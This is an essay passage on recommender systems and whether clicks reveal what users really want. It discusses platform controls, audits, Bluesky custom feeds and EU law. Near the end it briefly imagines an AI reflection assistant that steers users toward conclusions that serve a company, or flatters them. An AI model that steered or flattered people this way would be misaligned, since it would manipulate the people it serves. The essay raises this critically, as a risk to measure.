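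Experiments can test whether people's use of a platform reflects what they want. Morewedge and colleagues cite one that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, they used Facebook 22% less and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. They may instead have discovered that they liked life without Facebook, but either way, their earlier use was a poor guide to what they would choose after trying the alternative. The improvement in well-being is less certain, because a phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect on happiness or life satisfaction.

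In Slow Boring's *The case against Meta*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias recalls a teacher who recommended a three-volume history of government to him because Yglesias had enjoyed similar books. He thinks the teacher was guessing what would help him become a better version of himself, whereas software that maximises viewing selects what will keep people watching. He therefore objects when companies say that they show people what "interests" them. People feel satisfied after something interesting, he says, but many feel guilty after watching Instagram's short videos.

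Yglesias also says that his authentic preference is to stop eating random snacks, and that he deceives himself when he sees chips at a party and thinks one won't hurt. That may be true of him, but feeling guilty doesn't establish it, because people can feel guilty about harmless pleasures. He suggests another test: whether people will pay. He argues that a subscription newsletter needs readers who are proud to subscribe, while Facebook and Instagram work best as businesses when they are free. This test favors his own business, since he sells a newsletter, and it doesn't always work. The drama viewers in Bao's study paid for each episode and still seem to have watched more than they planned.

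### The case for believing what people do

The business analyst Ben Thompson has often pointed out that what users say they want differs from what they do. Krycho's *Revealed and Stated Preferences* criticises him and other analysts for relying too much on behaviour. But Thompson has a point. Ruth gives up nothing by telling her sister that she wants to watch less, whereas she loses sleep by staying on the app. Economists have long trusted choices over answers for this reason. In a passage that Yglesias quotes, though, Thompson finds Instagram's recommended videos much more interesting than his friends' posts and feels "a bit guilty" about watching them.

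People also have limited insight into their own tastes. Despite their criticisms, Morewedge and colleagues reject replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because someone may know that she likes one plate of nachos better than another without knowing why. They accept that behaviour can reveal preferences nobody knew about, and that people enjoy many recommendations and learn from some. Recommendations can also introduce people to things they wouldn't have known to ask for. Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media’s Original Sin* criticises the habit of calling clicks revealed preferences, but it credits recommendations with helping people find mathematics lessons and a community of readers on TikTok, and says that Every itself, an online publication, wouldn't exist without them.

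Ruby Thelot, who teaches design and media theory at New York University, offers a bolder defence in an article published by the venture capital firm a16z. 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn’t Real* reports on the article and attacks it. "Enshittification" is the writer Cory Doctorow's word for the idea that platforms get worse once they have locked users in. Thelot replies that social media has more users than ever and that the people complaining have mostly outgrown it. He cites a 2026 survey in which customers rated their satisfaction with social media at 75 out of 100, slightly higher than before.

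404 Media objects that the survey covered things like loading speed, reliability and the relevance of ads, and notes that a16z has invested in social media companies. It cites a poll in which 52% of Americans said they spent too much time on social media and 35% said it stressed them out. Both sets of answers can be true, because someone can find an app fast and its ads relevant and still want to use it less. Some of the other polls it cites are about whether social media harms society or should be banned for children. Those results are relevant to the effects on other people, but they are weak evidence about whether adults get what they want from their own feeds. The 52% figure is better evidence against Thelot, though nearly half of the people polled did not make that complaint.

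The writer Dan Williams is more pessimistic, according to Slow Boring's *More streaming video is bad*. He argues that social media has made content more democratic and that critics should blame the audience, rather than algorithms, for the results. This defends the algorithms' inferences about what people want as accurate, but it does not defend the content people get. The YouTube study by Chen and colleagues supports his argument, but the experiment on X suggests that an audience's choices partly result from what a platform has shown it. Yglesias looks for a middle position. He complains that academics and journalists sometimes describe algorithms as an alien force that brainwashes people against their will.

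Engineers could accept the psychological criticism and still learn from behaviour if they used a better theory of it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, habits are partly a way to avoid the effort of planning, and a decision someone thinks over for ten minutes is better evidence of their values than one they make in a second. They say this may help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that simplicity alone can't separate sensible explanations of behaviour from absurd ones. The assumption is reasonable, but a system that relied on it would misjudge someone who spends an hour talking herself into a purchase she knew at once was a mistake.

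### Who decides which wish is the true one?

When a user's clicks conflict with her plans, someone has to decide which the software should follow. The paternalism objection is that a company could then overrule what she does on the grounds that she would want something else if she were wiser, and she couldn't prove the company wrong. A company that follows her clicks at least has to respond to something she did.

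The critics' examples also tend to favour the tastes of educated people. Morewedge and colleagues contrast the highbrow films on Netflix users' watch lists with the lowbrow shows they end up streaming, and Yglesias remembers a long history book. But for a tired nurse with an Iranian drama on her list, a baking contest may be the better choice that night. Even Rob Horning, a harsh critic of consumer culture, worries in Real Life's *I Write the Songs* that such criticism implies there is "a correct way to consume".

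Some of the proposed remedies have the same difficulty. Morewedge and colleagues suggest training software on people who make better decisions or are in a better state, such as safer drivers or happier users. Most people would agree on what makes a driver safer, but happier users may be happier because they have money and free time, in which case copying what they watch would not make anyone else happier. A rule based on the majority's regrets has a similar problem. If 70 out of 100 people regret watching axe videos late at night, hiding the videos from everyone after eleven would not serve the 30 who are glad they watched.

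The best reply to this objection is that no neutral option exists. X's engineers decided how much a reply should count, and any service that ranks by clicks favors the wishes people act on quickly. The objection is therefore strongest against a company that secretly substitutes its own idea of a good evening for the user's, and much weaker against one that lets Ruth set a limit and respects it. Even then, someone must decide how hard it should be for her to override the limit at midnight. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that many people will accept a limit they can't easily override.

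Experiments like theirs can show whether people accept restraints on themselves and keep them, but not whether a choice Ruth makes in the morning should bind her at night. That depends on what gives a choice its authority, which people could disagree about even if they agreed on all the evidence.

### Wants that a feed supplies

Horning wrote his essay in 2020, when the US government was threatening to ban TikTok. One commentator had claimed that the app could train its users to like Chinese propaganda, as food is used to train a dog. Horning rejects this idea of mind control as paranoid. But he also rejects technology analyst Eugene Wei's flattering account, in which TikTok learns what people like while they enjoy themselves. Both accounts leave out how users and software change each other.

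Horning's own argument, which draws on Eric Drott's work on music streaming, begins with the claim that nobody is born with a taste in music. Taste depends on company and habit, and so does the wish for something new, since people can enjoy an album more each time they play it. Streaming services first advertised the size of their catalogs, and later their skill at finding the perfect next song. In Drott's view, this "fabricates a need" by persuading people surrounded by music that they lack something. When the service supplies what seemed to be missing, listeners think they have discovered something about themselves. Horning concludes that recommendation creates the desires it supposedly finds, and that people open these apps when they "want to want something".

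An obvious reply is that other people have always shaped what we want. Drott himself mentions record-shop clerks and older siblings who told people what to listen to. Horning seems more worried about the loss of company than about software corrupting people's taste, since he accepts that taste was never purely the listener's own. If Ruth's sister lends her a record, Ruth can ask why, argue about it and lend one back. Drawing on the Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma, Horning fears that people now get their pleasures without having to deal with anyone else. This is a fair worry about someone scrolling alone, but recommendations can also lead people to others who share an interest, as they did for readers on TikTok.

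Some of these claims can be tested. Researchers have found ways recommendations could change tastes, though so far they have measured mostly small effects. To find out whether services create the need for help with choosing, researchers could remove recommendations from a random group of listeners for several months. If those listeners were soon content with old albums and friends' suggestions, Drott's claim would look more plausible. If they missed the recommendations, the result would be harder to interpret, because people miss things they have learned to depend on as well as things that are useful. No such experiment could confirm Horning's larger theory of society, that capitalism depends on people always wanting more.

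In *Prosthetic Desirer*, Karlson-Carp extends the argument from songs to AI assistants. She borrows the critic Andrea Long Chu's idea that people fundamentally want someone else to do their desiring. Wanting things is uncomfortable because a person may fail to get them, and others may notice. AI products seem to relieve this discomfort by wanting things for the user. People who rely on them for this lose practice at wanting and can also feel less responsible for what happens. Karlson-Carp stresses that the software desires nothing and that its users imagine a mind behind it.

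One of her examples is an advertisement for an assistant that tells people whether to brush their teeth, fold their clothes or make breakfast first. She recognises the paralysis it is supposed to cure, but she feels it when she is hungover or ashamed of wanting things she hasn't managed to get. She therefore thinks the app treats a problem with her life as a scheduling problem.

That may be true of Karlson-Carp, but the advertisement was ostensibly aimed at people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Someone who loses an hour each morning to such decisions might use the saved time to pursue something she badly wants. Karlson-Carp grants that nobody knows perfectly what they want, with or without machines. Her evidence is an advertisement, a staff meeting about teaching software and her own experience, interpreted through psychoanalysis. A trial could give such assistants to a random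 group and count how many projects of their own people started and kept up. It couldn't show whether the struggle to want something has value in itself, which seems to be her main concern in the essay.

### Traps built from accurate knowledge

A company can also know what people like and use that knowledge for its own benefit. In *Captivating algorithms*, Seaver (2018) describes fieldwork between 2011 and 2016 with people who build music recommenders in the United States. The chief scientist of a personalised radio company, whom Seaver calls Mike, said his job was to make sure the music was "awesome". He also said that the service played hits to listeners in their first week because he was "just trying to get you hooked".

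Seaver compares recommenders to animal traps. In 1900 the curator Otis Mason wrote that a hunter who designs a trap must know what each species eats, what it likes and what its weaknesses are. The trap serves the hunter, however well the hunter knows the animal and however much the animal likes the bait. Evidence that a service accurately models its users therefore doesn't show that it serves their interests.

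Seaver also explains how retaining users became the measure of a recommender's success. Researchers once judged recommenders mainly by how well they predicted ratings, as measured by root mean square error. If software predicts that Ruth will give two films 4 and 3 stars and she gives them 5 and 1, the errors are 1 and 2, the average of their squares is 2.5, and the square root of that average is about 1.6. In 2009 Netflix awarded $1 million to a team that had reduced its error by 10%, but it never used the winning system. By then it was moving from posting DVDs to streaming, and it focused more on keeping subscribers watching.

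The change also had a scientific reason. People often rate the same film differently on different days. If Ruth gives a film 3 stars one week and 5 the next, the best single prediction is 4, which is wrong by a star both times. Studies found that, beyond a certain point, more accurate predictions didn't make users more satisfied. Engineers began to treat continued use as evidence of satisfaction. In Seaver's account, this eased a tension between developers, who wanted to help users, and business people, who wanted to capture them.

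Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies collect more behavioural data than they need to improve their services, and use the surplus to predict and influence what people do for the benefit of business customers.

Designers' standard defence is that persuasion is voluntary by definition. BJ Fogg, who founded a laboratory at Stanford University to study how computers persuade people, makes this argument, and Nir Eyal, who trained there and wrote the business book *Hooked*, says much the same. Seaver doubts that persuasion and coercion are distinct enough to support this defence, since an animal also walks into a trap of its own accord.

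Subscription services have a better defence because their customers can leave. Someone who pays for a radio service every month probably thinks it is worth the money, unless she has forgotten to cancel. The defence is weaker for services that sell advertising, since they can earn as much from an hour that a user regrets as from one she enjoys. Mike's talk of hooking people may also have been partly bravado. Seaver's fieldwork is good evidence of how some engineers thought about their work, but it didn't measure whether their listeners were worse off.

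Outsiders can test whose interests come first by looking at what a company does when its measures conflict. Zuckerberg's reported reluctance to give up interactions on Facebook supports the critics. Meta's use of surveys on Reels supports the defence a little, but because the change benefited both users and the company, it doesn't show what Meta would have sacrificed if it had to choose.

Seaver himself argues that people always live inside arrangements that others have designed, and that they should try to turn these traps to better ends rather than escape them. This is a useful warning against treating a bookshop or a chronological feed as free of anyone's influence, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

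### Treating people as profiles

The legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy objects to profiling even when the profile is accurate. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) uses the term "data behaviourism" for predicting people's preferences without considering their motives or what they say about themselves. Her argument assumes that people can give reasons for what they do and dispute what others say about them. A profile combines fragments of a person's behaviour with patterns found across many people, and no one asks the person to explain themselves. Software then adjusts what they see or receive to fit the profile, governing them while bypassing their ability to reason and object.

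*Of Data and Men*, Rouvroy's (2016) report for the Council of Europe, warns that categories such as merit and need are coming to emerge from data instead of from politics or agreement. Suppose a college gives grants to students in need. If officials define need by family income, a student can object that this ignores the cost of caring for her father, and voters can demand a different definition. If software instead finds that students who log in after midnight tend to need help, nobody has chosen that criterion on principle, so the student has no reasoning to dispute. Rouvroy also defends the slowness of courts because delay gives people time to contest a rule.

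A critic can reply that nobody wants a hearing before a system picks the next song, because questions take time and a rough guess is often good enough when a mistake wastes only a few seconds. Officials also put people into categories, and a hearing may favour those who speak well. Rouvroy's argument therefore seems much stronger for job advertisements and medical treatment than for playlists. Some ethicists make a similar objection to predicting what an unconscious patient would want.

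People can also respond to a profile by muting an account or choosing "not interested". Rouvroy could reply that the software processes these responses as more behavioural data, without the reasons behind them. Researchers could test whether people who live with profiles become less willing to explain or defend their choices. But evidence that the predictions are accurate can't refute her, because her central claim is about what people owe one another, and she says that whether the predictions work isn't crucial to her inquiry.

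In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2025) borrows Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. On his account, people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse and when they understand themselves. He describes someone who skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds, and he lists six possible explanations, including that she likes such videos, that she thinks them a waste of time but finds them eye-catching, that she hates the video, and that she stopped scrolling because her spouse was talking. He says a system that records only her behaviour can't tell which explanation is right.

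More data can rule out some explanations for a user's pauses, such as interruptions by a talkative spouse. If a fifth of these pauses are interruptions and they happen independently, the chance that five in a row are all interruptions is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But more data still can't easily show whether the user paused out of liking or temptation.

Brown also gives one of the best arguments for recommendations. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". A good friend sometimes notices something about a person before that person does, and Brown thinks a feed can prompt the same kind of discovery. House's experience complicates Rouvroy's claim, because the profile led her to reflect on herself even though neither company had asked her to.

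Another philosopher, Casey Doyle, objects to letting algorithms tell us about our own minds. He gives the example of someone who believes she is angry only because an Amazon wristband analysed her voice and reported anger. The device relies on generalisations about other people, but what she believes and wants is up to her. Brown replies that Netflix's recommendations raised a question for House, which she answered herself rather than deferring to Netflix. He adds that it can be reasonable to consult the experience of similar people about a personal decision, such as whether to have children.

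Brown worries more that people may misread why they see something. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative, and she starts seeing less of her family. But the software may have shown her the posts only because of where she lives. Recommendations are a much better source of self-knowledge when people know what the software based them on.

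### When preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a system that knew all of a person's preferences shouldn't simply try to satisfy them. Their first reason is that a preference only ranks options, while people base their rankings on values such as health, honesty or beauty. For example, two people may both choose a vegetable salad over steak, one for her health and the other for the sake of animals. If they were then offered chicken, the first might accept it and the second refuse, and a system that had recorded only their earlier choice couldn't predict the difference.

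They also argue that values don't always fit on one scale. Someone might have to choose between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A utility function can't represent this. If U(stay) = U(move), then adding $100 to the first option should tip the balance:

U(stay + $100) > U(move)

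But she would probably be just as undecided after the offer of $100, so the two options weren't equal. A defender of utility could say that she does have a ranking and hasn't worked it out yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences, though it can be hard for an observer to tell whether someone has no ranking or is still working it out.

Preferences also change, sometimes for bad reasons. People who have few opportunities may come to want little, and an addictive environment can make people want to stay in it. A system designed only to satisfy current preferences would count satisfying either preference as a success. Satisfying other preferences would be unfair to third parties. For example, most users might enjoy an assistant that wrote out copyrighted stories, but adding up users' enjoyment would leave out the writers' claim to their work.

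Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. For a general assistant, they propose the ideal of a good human assistant, who would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, respect the user's values and freedom to change them, and refuse to harm others. They think developers already do something like this without saying so. The people who compare answers during training often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so their choices are evidence about a standard, not just about what they want for themselves.

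A defender of preferences as the target could reply that reflective preferences already take reasons and values into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps when a person is ignorant or mistaken, but it doesn't help when her preferences change without her learning anything new. If Ruth gradually stops caring about axes and takes up pottery, neither version of her is better informed, so fuller information can't determine which one the system should serve.

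The paternalism objection applies here too, since an assistant that follows an ideal of good assistance may decline to do what its user asks. It would be hard for everyone affected to agree on a standard, and until they do, the company that writes it decides. The proposed ideal reduces this danger by telling the assistant to leave hard choices to the user. Researchers could test whether people who use such an assistant are happier with the decisions they make. Moral philosophers have long asked whether satisfying preferences is what matters.

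The argument is weakest for small tasks, as its proponents accept. People buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can represent those trade-offs well enough. An assistant can order the sanding belts Ruth prefers, but if she is choosing between her salary and a life of restoring axes, it should set out what she would give up with each choice and let her decide.

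## Letting people correct what a system has inferred

A person who notices that a system has misjudged what she wants can sometimes tell it so. Whether this helps depends on how the system combines her correction with its record of her behaviour.

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines a woman whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks the woman reads everything she can find about the illness and watches videos explaining it. The results are reassuring, and she moves on. But her feed may keep showing her posts about the illness because her earlier behavior showed an interest in it. The software's inference was right at the time, but it went out of date when the results arrived, and the log has no record of them.

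### Three ways to treat an instruction

Suppose the feed shows any video that scores above 0.05, and her two weeks of reading have raised the score of videos about the illness to 0.10. She then asks the app to stop showing them.

The software can treat her request as a fixed rule and remove these videos before it ranks anything, whatever their score, as X does with posts containing muted words. It can instead treat the request as one more signal and subtract, say, 0.08 from their score. The score falls to 0.02 and the videos disappear, but if each related article she opens adds 0.02, opening two from a worried cousin will raise it to 0.06 and bring the videos back. Or the software can make a temporary adjustment, subtracting 0.08 for three days. On the fourth day the score returns to 0.10, unless her profile has changed.

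Her feed would look the same on the first evening in all three cases. She can't tell how the app has treated her request until the topic comes back, and if it doesn't, she may never find out.

### How long should a removal last?

Trattner, who researches news recommender systems, asks why last month's behaviour should count for more than a deliberate request today. He accepts that a "show less" button can keep adapting to what people do, provided they know it does. But if someone asks for a pause or a removal, he thinks it should last for the stated period unless they deliberately change it. He also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their profile, and to know what will appear in its place, such as accounts they follow or whatever is popular.

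One objection is that people change their minds without updating their settings. If the friend falls ill a month later, a lasting removal could hide an article that would now help. Trattner would limit the removal to unsolicited recommendations, so the user could still search for the illness and see posts from a newspaper she follows. She could find most of what she needed this way, but might miss an article she didn't know to look for. If she searches for the subject again, the app could ask whether she wants to undo the removal.

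Deciding what a removal covers is also hard. If she rejects videos about the illness, the software has to determine whether that includes a charity run for a hospital. Trattner expects it to misclassify some videos and wants the app to show how it interpreted a request so that the user can correct any mistakes.

The case for making a removal last is strongest when the subject is a temptation. Someone trying to give up gambling may remove betting videos in the morning and watch one at midnight. Software that treats the midnight view as a change of mind undoes the removal just when they need it. Some people would probably want a removal that is hard to undo, as some did with the phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested.

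### What the platforms let people change

Until recently, people had few ways to see what a feed had inferred about them, because the inferences were lists of numbers. In an example from Instagram's statement in the Civic Tech Field Guide, the system gives a photo of one of Colman Domingo's outfits coordinates close to those of his stylist's video about menswear and the topic "men's fashion". Language models can now describe groups of similar items in words, so Instagram can show people a list of topics and let them edit it.

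Instagram calls this tool Your Algorithm. The company began testing it on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, added it to the Explore page the following April and then extended it to the main feed (Social Media Today, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). On 13 October 2026, Facebook introduced a version that lets people add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). *Social media’s next evolution* (Ammon News, 2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, describes similar tools on TikTok and on Threads, Meta's rival to X.

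| Control | What people can change | Time limit | Can later behaviour override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | See inferred topics, add some, remove others | None announced | Unclear |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Describe interests and give feedback in their own words | None announced | Probably, since Meta combines instructions with other signals |
| Threads, Dear Algo | Ask in a public post for more or less of something | Three days | Unclear |
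| Threads, Your Algo | Make the same kind of request privately | One, three or seven days | Unclear |
| TikTok, Manage Topics | Move a slider for a broad topic, such as sports or food | None announced | Unclear, but no setting removes a topic entirely |
| TikTok, keyword filters | Limit videos that match a word or related words | None announced | Probably not |

TikTok's keyword filters come closest to a fixed rule. They catch related words, so someone who filters out "remodeling" will also avoid "renovation". Meta's *User Control* describes a similar option to hide posts that contain chosen words or emojis. But according to the same page, pressing "Not interested" informs the recommendation systems, and hiding a single post trains them to show fewer like it, so Meta treats both as signals.

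Requests on Threads are temporary. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* explains that people can therefore follow an event without permanently changing their feed, and can copy someone else's request by reposting it. A short limit suits a football tournament better than it suits the patient's friend, who after seven days would have to ask again or rely on the old interest having faded. Posting the request publicly would also reveal to her followers that she had been reading about the illness.

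Instagram also lets people reset their recommendations. The reset discards useful inferences along with the outdated one, and the app then starts learning from their behaviour again. Trattner thinks some people will want a fresh start, but points out that someone who removes a single interest may expect it to stay removed.

These controls mainly concern topics. They suit a mistake like the shop's guess that Ruth likes fishing, but they do less to help her stop watching axe videos late at night, because she does like that topic. Companies have a reason to let people correct topics, since better-matched topics can increase engagement, but helping Ruth stop would reduce it.

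### Do the buttons work?

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation used data from volunteers to study YouTube's feedback buttons and concluded that the buttons often failed to stop unwanted recommendations. A newer audit found that TikTok's main feedback button had a large effect, at least for persistent users.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on simulated Android phones. To show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, an account watched 25 videos from a search, then every video on that subject in its feed. Cooking and betting each made up 89 of the next 200 videos, and fitness made up 76. Accounts that skipped everything saw 17 cooking videos and three on each of the other subjects.

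The researchers then copied the accounts by sending TikTok the same viewing history from new accounts. The copies had the same past but behaved differently from then on, so any lasting difference between their feeds was probably due to the new behaviour. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share on accounts with no history of watching cooking videos.

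At 4.75%, each account saw about ten cooking videos in 200. It marked every one that the researchers' software recognised, so the result took roughly ten button presses. TikTok puts that button in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video, and some people may not know it exists. The accounts also watched each cooking video before rejecting it, and TikTok's software evidently gave the rejection more weight than the view. A deliberate instruction can therefore outweigh behaviour when both concern the same video.

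The main experiment repeated the comparison five times for each subject. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting or skipping the subject and began watching it again. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account then saw significantly more of the subject than a copy that kept rejecting or skipping it.

| Subject | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
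|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse is hard to judge because the viewing looks the same whether someone is enjoying cooking videos again or giving in to the temptation of betting videos. The audit also doesn't show that a subject returns by itself, because the accounts that relapsed had watched videos about it again.

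Kaplan and colleagues warn that real people have many interests, respond to videos in more ways than a program does, and may be less persistent. A statistically significant drop can also fall short of what a user expects. If she asked for no betting videos and sees 4 in 200 instead of 40, the button has removed 90% of them, but she may reasonably say that it doesn't work.

Such findings may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that an attempt to repeat earlier audits after three years produced significantly different results. Small changes in the chosen subjects or how the accounts behaved could also alter the outcome. The audit by Kaplan and colleagues tested one button on three subjects and didn't cover TikTok's topic sliders.

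### Feeds that people describe for themselves

Some researchers have gone further and let people build their whole feed by giving instructions. Most of this work uses Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own ranking software. In principle, this gives every user full control, but *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025) points out that writing such software from scratch takes technical knowledge, and that people also struggle to turn their preferences into a program.

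A system called Bonsai (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do the programming. A user starts by describing the feed she wants. The software suggests accounts and other sources, along with a list of things to include or limit, and she can edit all of it. She also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity should count. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against her instructions.

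Bonsai shows the difference between a rule and a preference. If Ruth marks politics "never show", matching posts score 0 and the software removes them. If she marks it "show less often", they score 1 or 2 and can still appear. According to Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?*, ordinary language also lets people make requests that keywords can't easily express, such as for posts that are funny or not depressing.

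But a rule works only as well as the model applies it. Seven people checked samples of posts from 14 Bonsai feeds against the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant. They judged that another 7% should have been excluded under those instructions, which would be two or three posts in a feed of 35.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Some were relieved that their behaviour no longer trained the feed. One said they could like or repost something without worrying about what they would see next. Another had used Twitter's controls to ask for less of something but kept seeing it. A third participant was content with Twitter, where "not interested" seemed to work.

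Four participants put in a lot of effort and thought it worthwhile, and five were satisfied after a few small edits. The other six found that their first feed fell short, and either stopped using it or built another that suited them better. One of these six had asked for posts from local people, and Bonsai made suggestions even though it had no data on where people lived. A control that accepts any sentence can therefore appear to offer more than it does.

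Stating a preference can be uncomfortable as well as difficult. One participant wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people couldn't ignore the conflict. If the system had learned from the posts they skipped, they wouldn't have had to write it. People may therefore leave some of what they most want out of their instructions, which is another reason not to treat stated preferences as complete.

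All but one of the participants were academics, and the study had no comparison group, so it is much stronger evidence that such feeds are possible than that most people would want one. Some difficulties seem fixable. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an interview that helps people notice gaps in what they have asked for. Participants significantly preferred the resulting feeds to feeds made from descriptions they wrote unaided. Good questions also helped with shopping agents.

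MySky, another Bluesky feed, combines instructions with inference. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University introduced it in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), which presents it as a product of years of work on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and other projects. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), MySky draws on posts from accounts a person follows, posts those accounts liked, posts on subjects or by authors the person has engaged with, and popular posts from elsewhere. It also takes into account whether a post seems constructive, and angry posts can qualify if they help people deal with a disagreement.

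According to Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, the settings panel in the AT Protocol's MySky shows the whole ranking process exactly as it runs. So a user could find out whether she saw a post because a friend liked it or because of her own past clicks, then change the settings. Stray invites other developers to copy MySky. The designers still decide what counts as constructive, but people can see that decision and pick another feed.

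More than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026. That shows some demand for such a feed, but not whether its users change the settings or are happier with what they see. An earlier count suggests most people don't look for alternatives. *Bluesky* (2024) found that 139,000 of the network's 5 million users, or 2.8%, had liked at least one custom feed. Likes are a rough measure, since someone can use a feed without liking it, and Meta and TikTok don't appear to have published comparable figures for their controls. But if the true share is close to 3%, even an excellent control leaves almost everyone with the default. Trattner likewise says that controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

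### Help with deciding what to ask for

A control also can't help someone who doesn't know what she wants to change. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that AI systems act as "thought partners" that help people work this out. Their name for the goal, "reflective equilibrium", comes from the philosopher John Rawls and means much the same as a reflective preference, based on information the person could feasibly have had at the time. They write the problem as a subtraction:

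error = what a person chooses − what she would choose on reflection

On their account, someone who trusts revealed preferences assumes that the error is close to zero. Designers of recommender systems allow for errors but assume that these errors average out among similar people. Designers of nudges, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, assume that most people err in the same direction.

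Suppose Ruth watches 40 minutes a night but would choose 10 on reflection, while her brother watches 10 but would choose 30 because it helps him unwind. She watches 30 minutes too much and he watches 20 too little, so on average they watch 5 minutes too much. A nudge that cut everyone's viewing by 5 minutes would remove the average error, but Ruth would still watch 25 minutes too much, and her brother would now watch 25 minutes too little.

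Ludwig and colleagues prefer the example of Save More Tomorrow, a retirement programme that let workers talk to a financial adviser and commit part of their future pay rises to savings. Of 315 employees offered advice, 286 were interested. Among those who met the adviser, 28% accepted an immediate increase in their savings, 56% chose to start with their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase, whereas a single default would have assigned them all the same option.

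Ludwig and colleagues think AI could offer this kind of help cheaply, by explaining options, predicting consequences and pointing out common mistakes. They asked GPT-4o whether a company should finish building an aircraft after a rival had made a better and cheaper one. The model advised them to ignore the money already spent, a point that 85% of students in an older study had missed. The model can therefore give good advice, but they didn't test whether people who read the advice would choose better.

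A system that helps people reflect can also steer their conclusions. Ruth's video app could offer an assistant that asks thoughtful questions about her evenings and reliably leads her to conclude that she values relaxation. Even an assistant with no commercial motive could flatter her by finding reasons for whatever she was already inclined to do. Ludwig and colleagues also say that software could do much of the reflecting for people. That would save effort but make any steering harder to notice.

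Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that without a measure of considered judgement, researchers could change people's choices without knowing whether they had helped. They suggest measuring how stable a choice is. Researchers would show a small random sample of users other suggestions and framings of the decision, and treat a choice that stays the same as closer to what the person would choose on reflection. They call this test imperfect. A stubborn person would pass it, and so would someone the assistant had thoroughly persuaded.

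A stricter test would vary the assistant as well. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant that helps them set a nightly viewing limit. One version starts by mentioning ten minutes, the other an hour. If the first group's limits average 15 minutes and the second's average 50, the opening suggestion strongly influenced the limits people chose. If both groups average about 25 minutes, the suggestion probably had little influence, though both versions could still share a bias that this comparison wouldn't detect.

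### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives people some control over recommender systems. As Trattner explains, Article 27 requires the platforms it covers to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and the ways people can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, people must be able to choose and change their preferred option directly. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

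Neither article creates a general right to a full reset. As Trattner describes it, Article 27 concerns explanation and access, so a platform could probably treat "not interested" as one signal among many and still comply, as long as it said so. The option in Article 38 would free the patient's friend from the outdated inference, but it would also remove the benefit of every useful one.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending complete and permanent resets, and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission considers them when assessing whether a platform has met its duties to protect minors. Trattner would extend the idea of lasting effects to adults. He sees an opportunity in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law that covers unfair personalisation among other things, but the Commission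 was still preparing it as of November 2026.

Any such rule would need a way to check compliance. Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears, compared with a suitable baseline. He adds that passing these tests wouldn't show that the controls reduce polarisation or improve anyone's mental health. Researchers could use copied accounts, like those Kaplan and colleagues used. They could give two accounts the same history, request a month's pause on one subject from only one of them, and have both open the same related article a week later. If the subject then reappeared in the feed of the account that had requested the pause, the platform would have treated the pause it promised as only one more signal about the user's interests.
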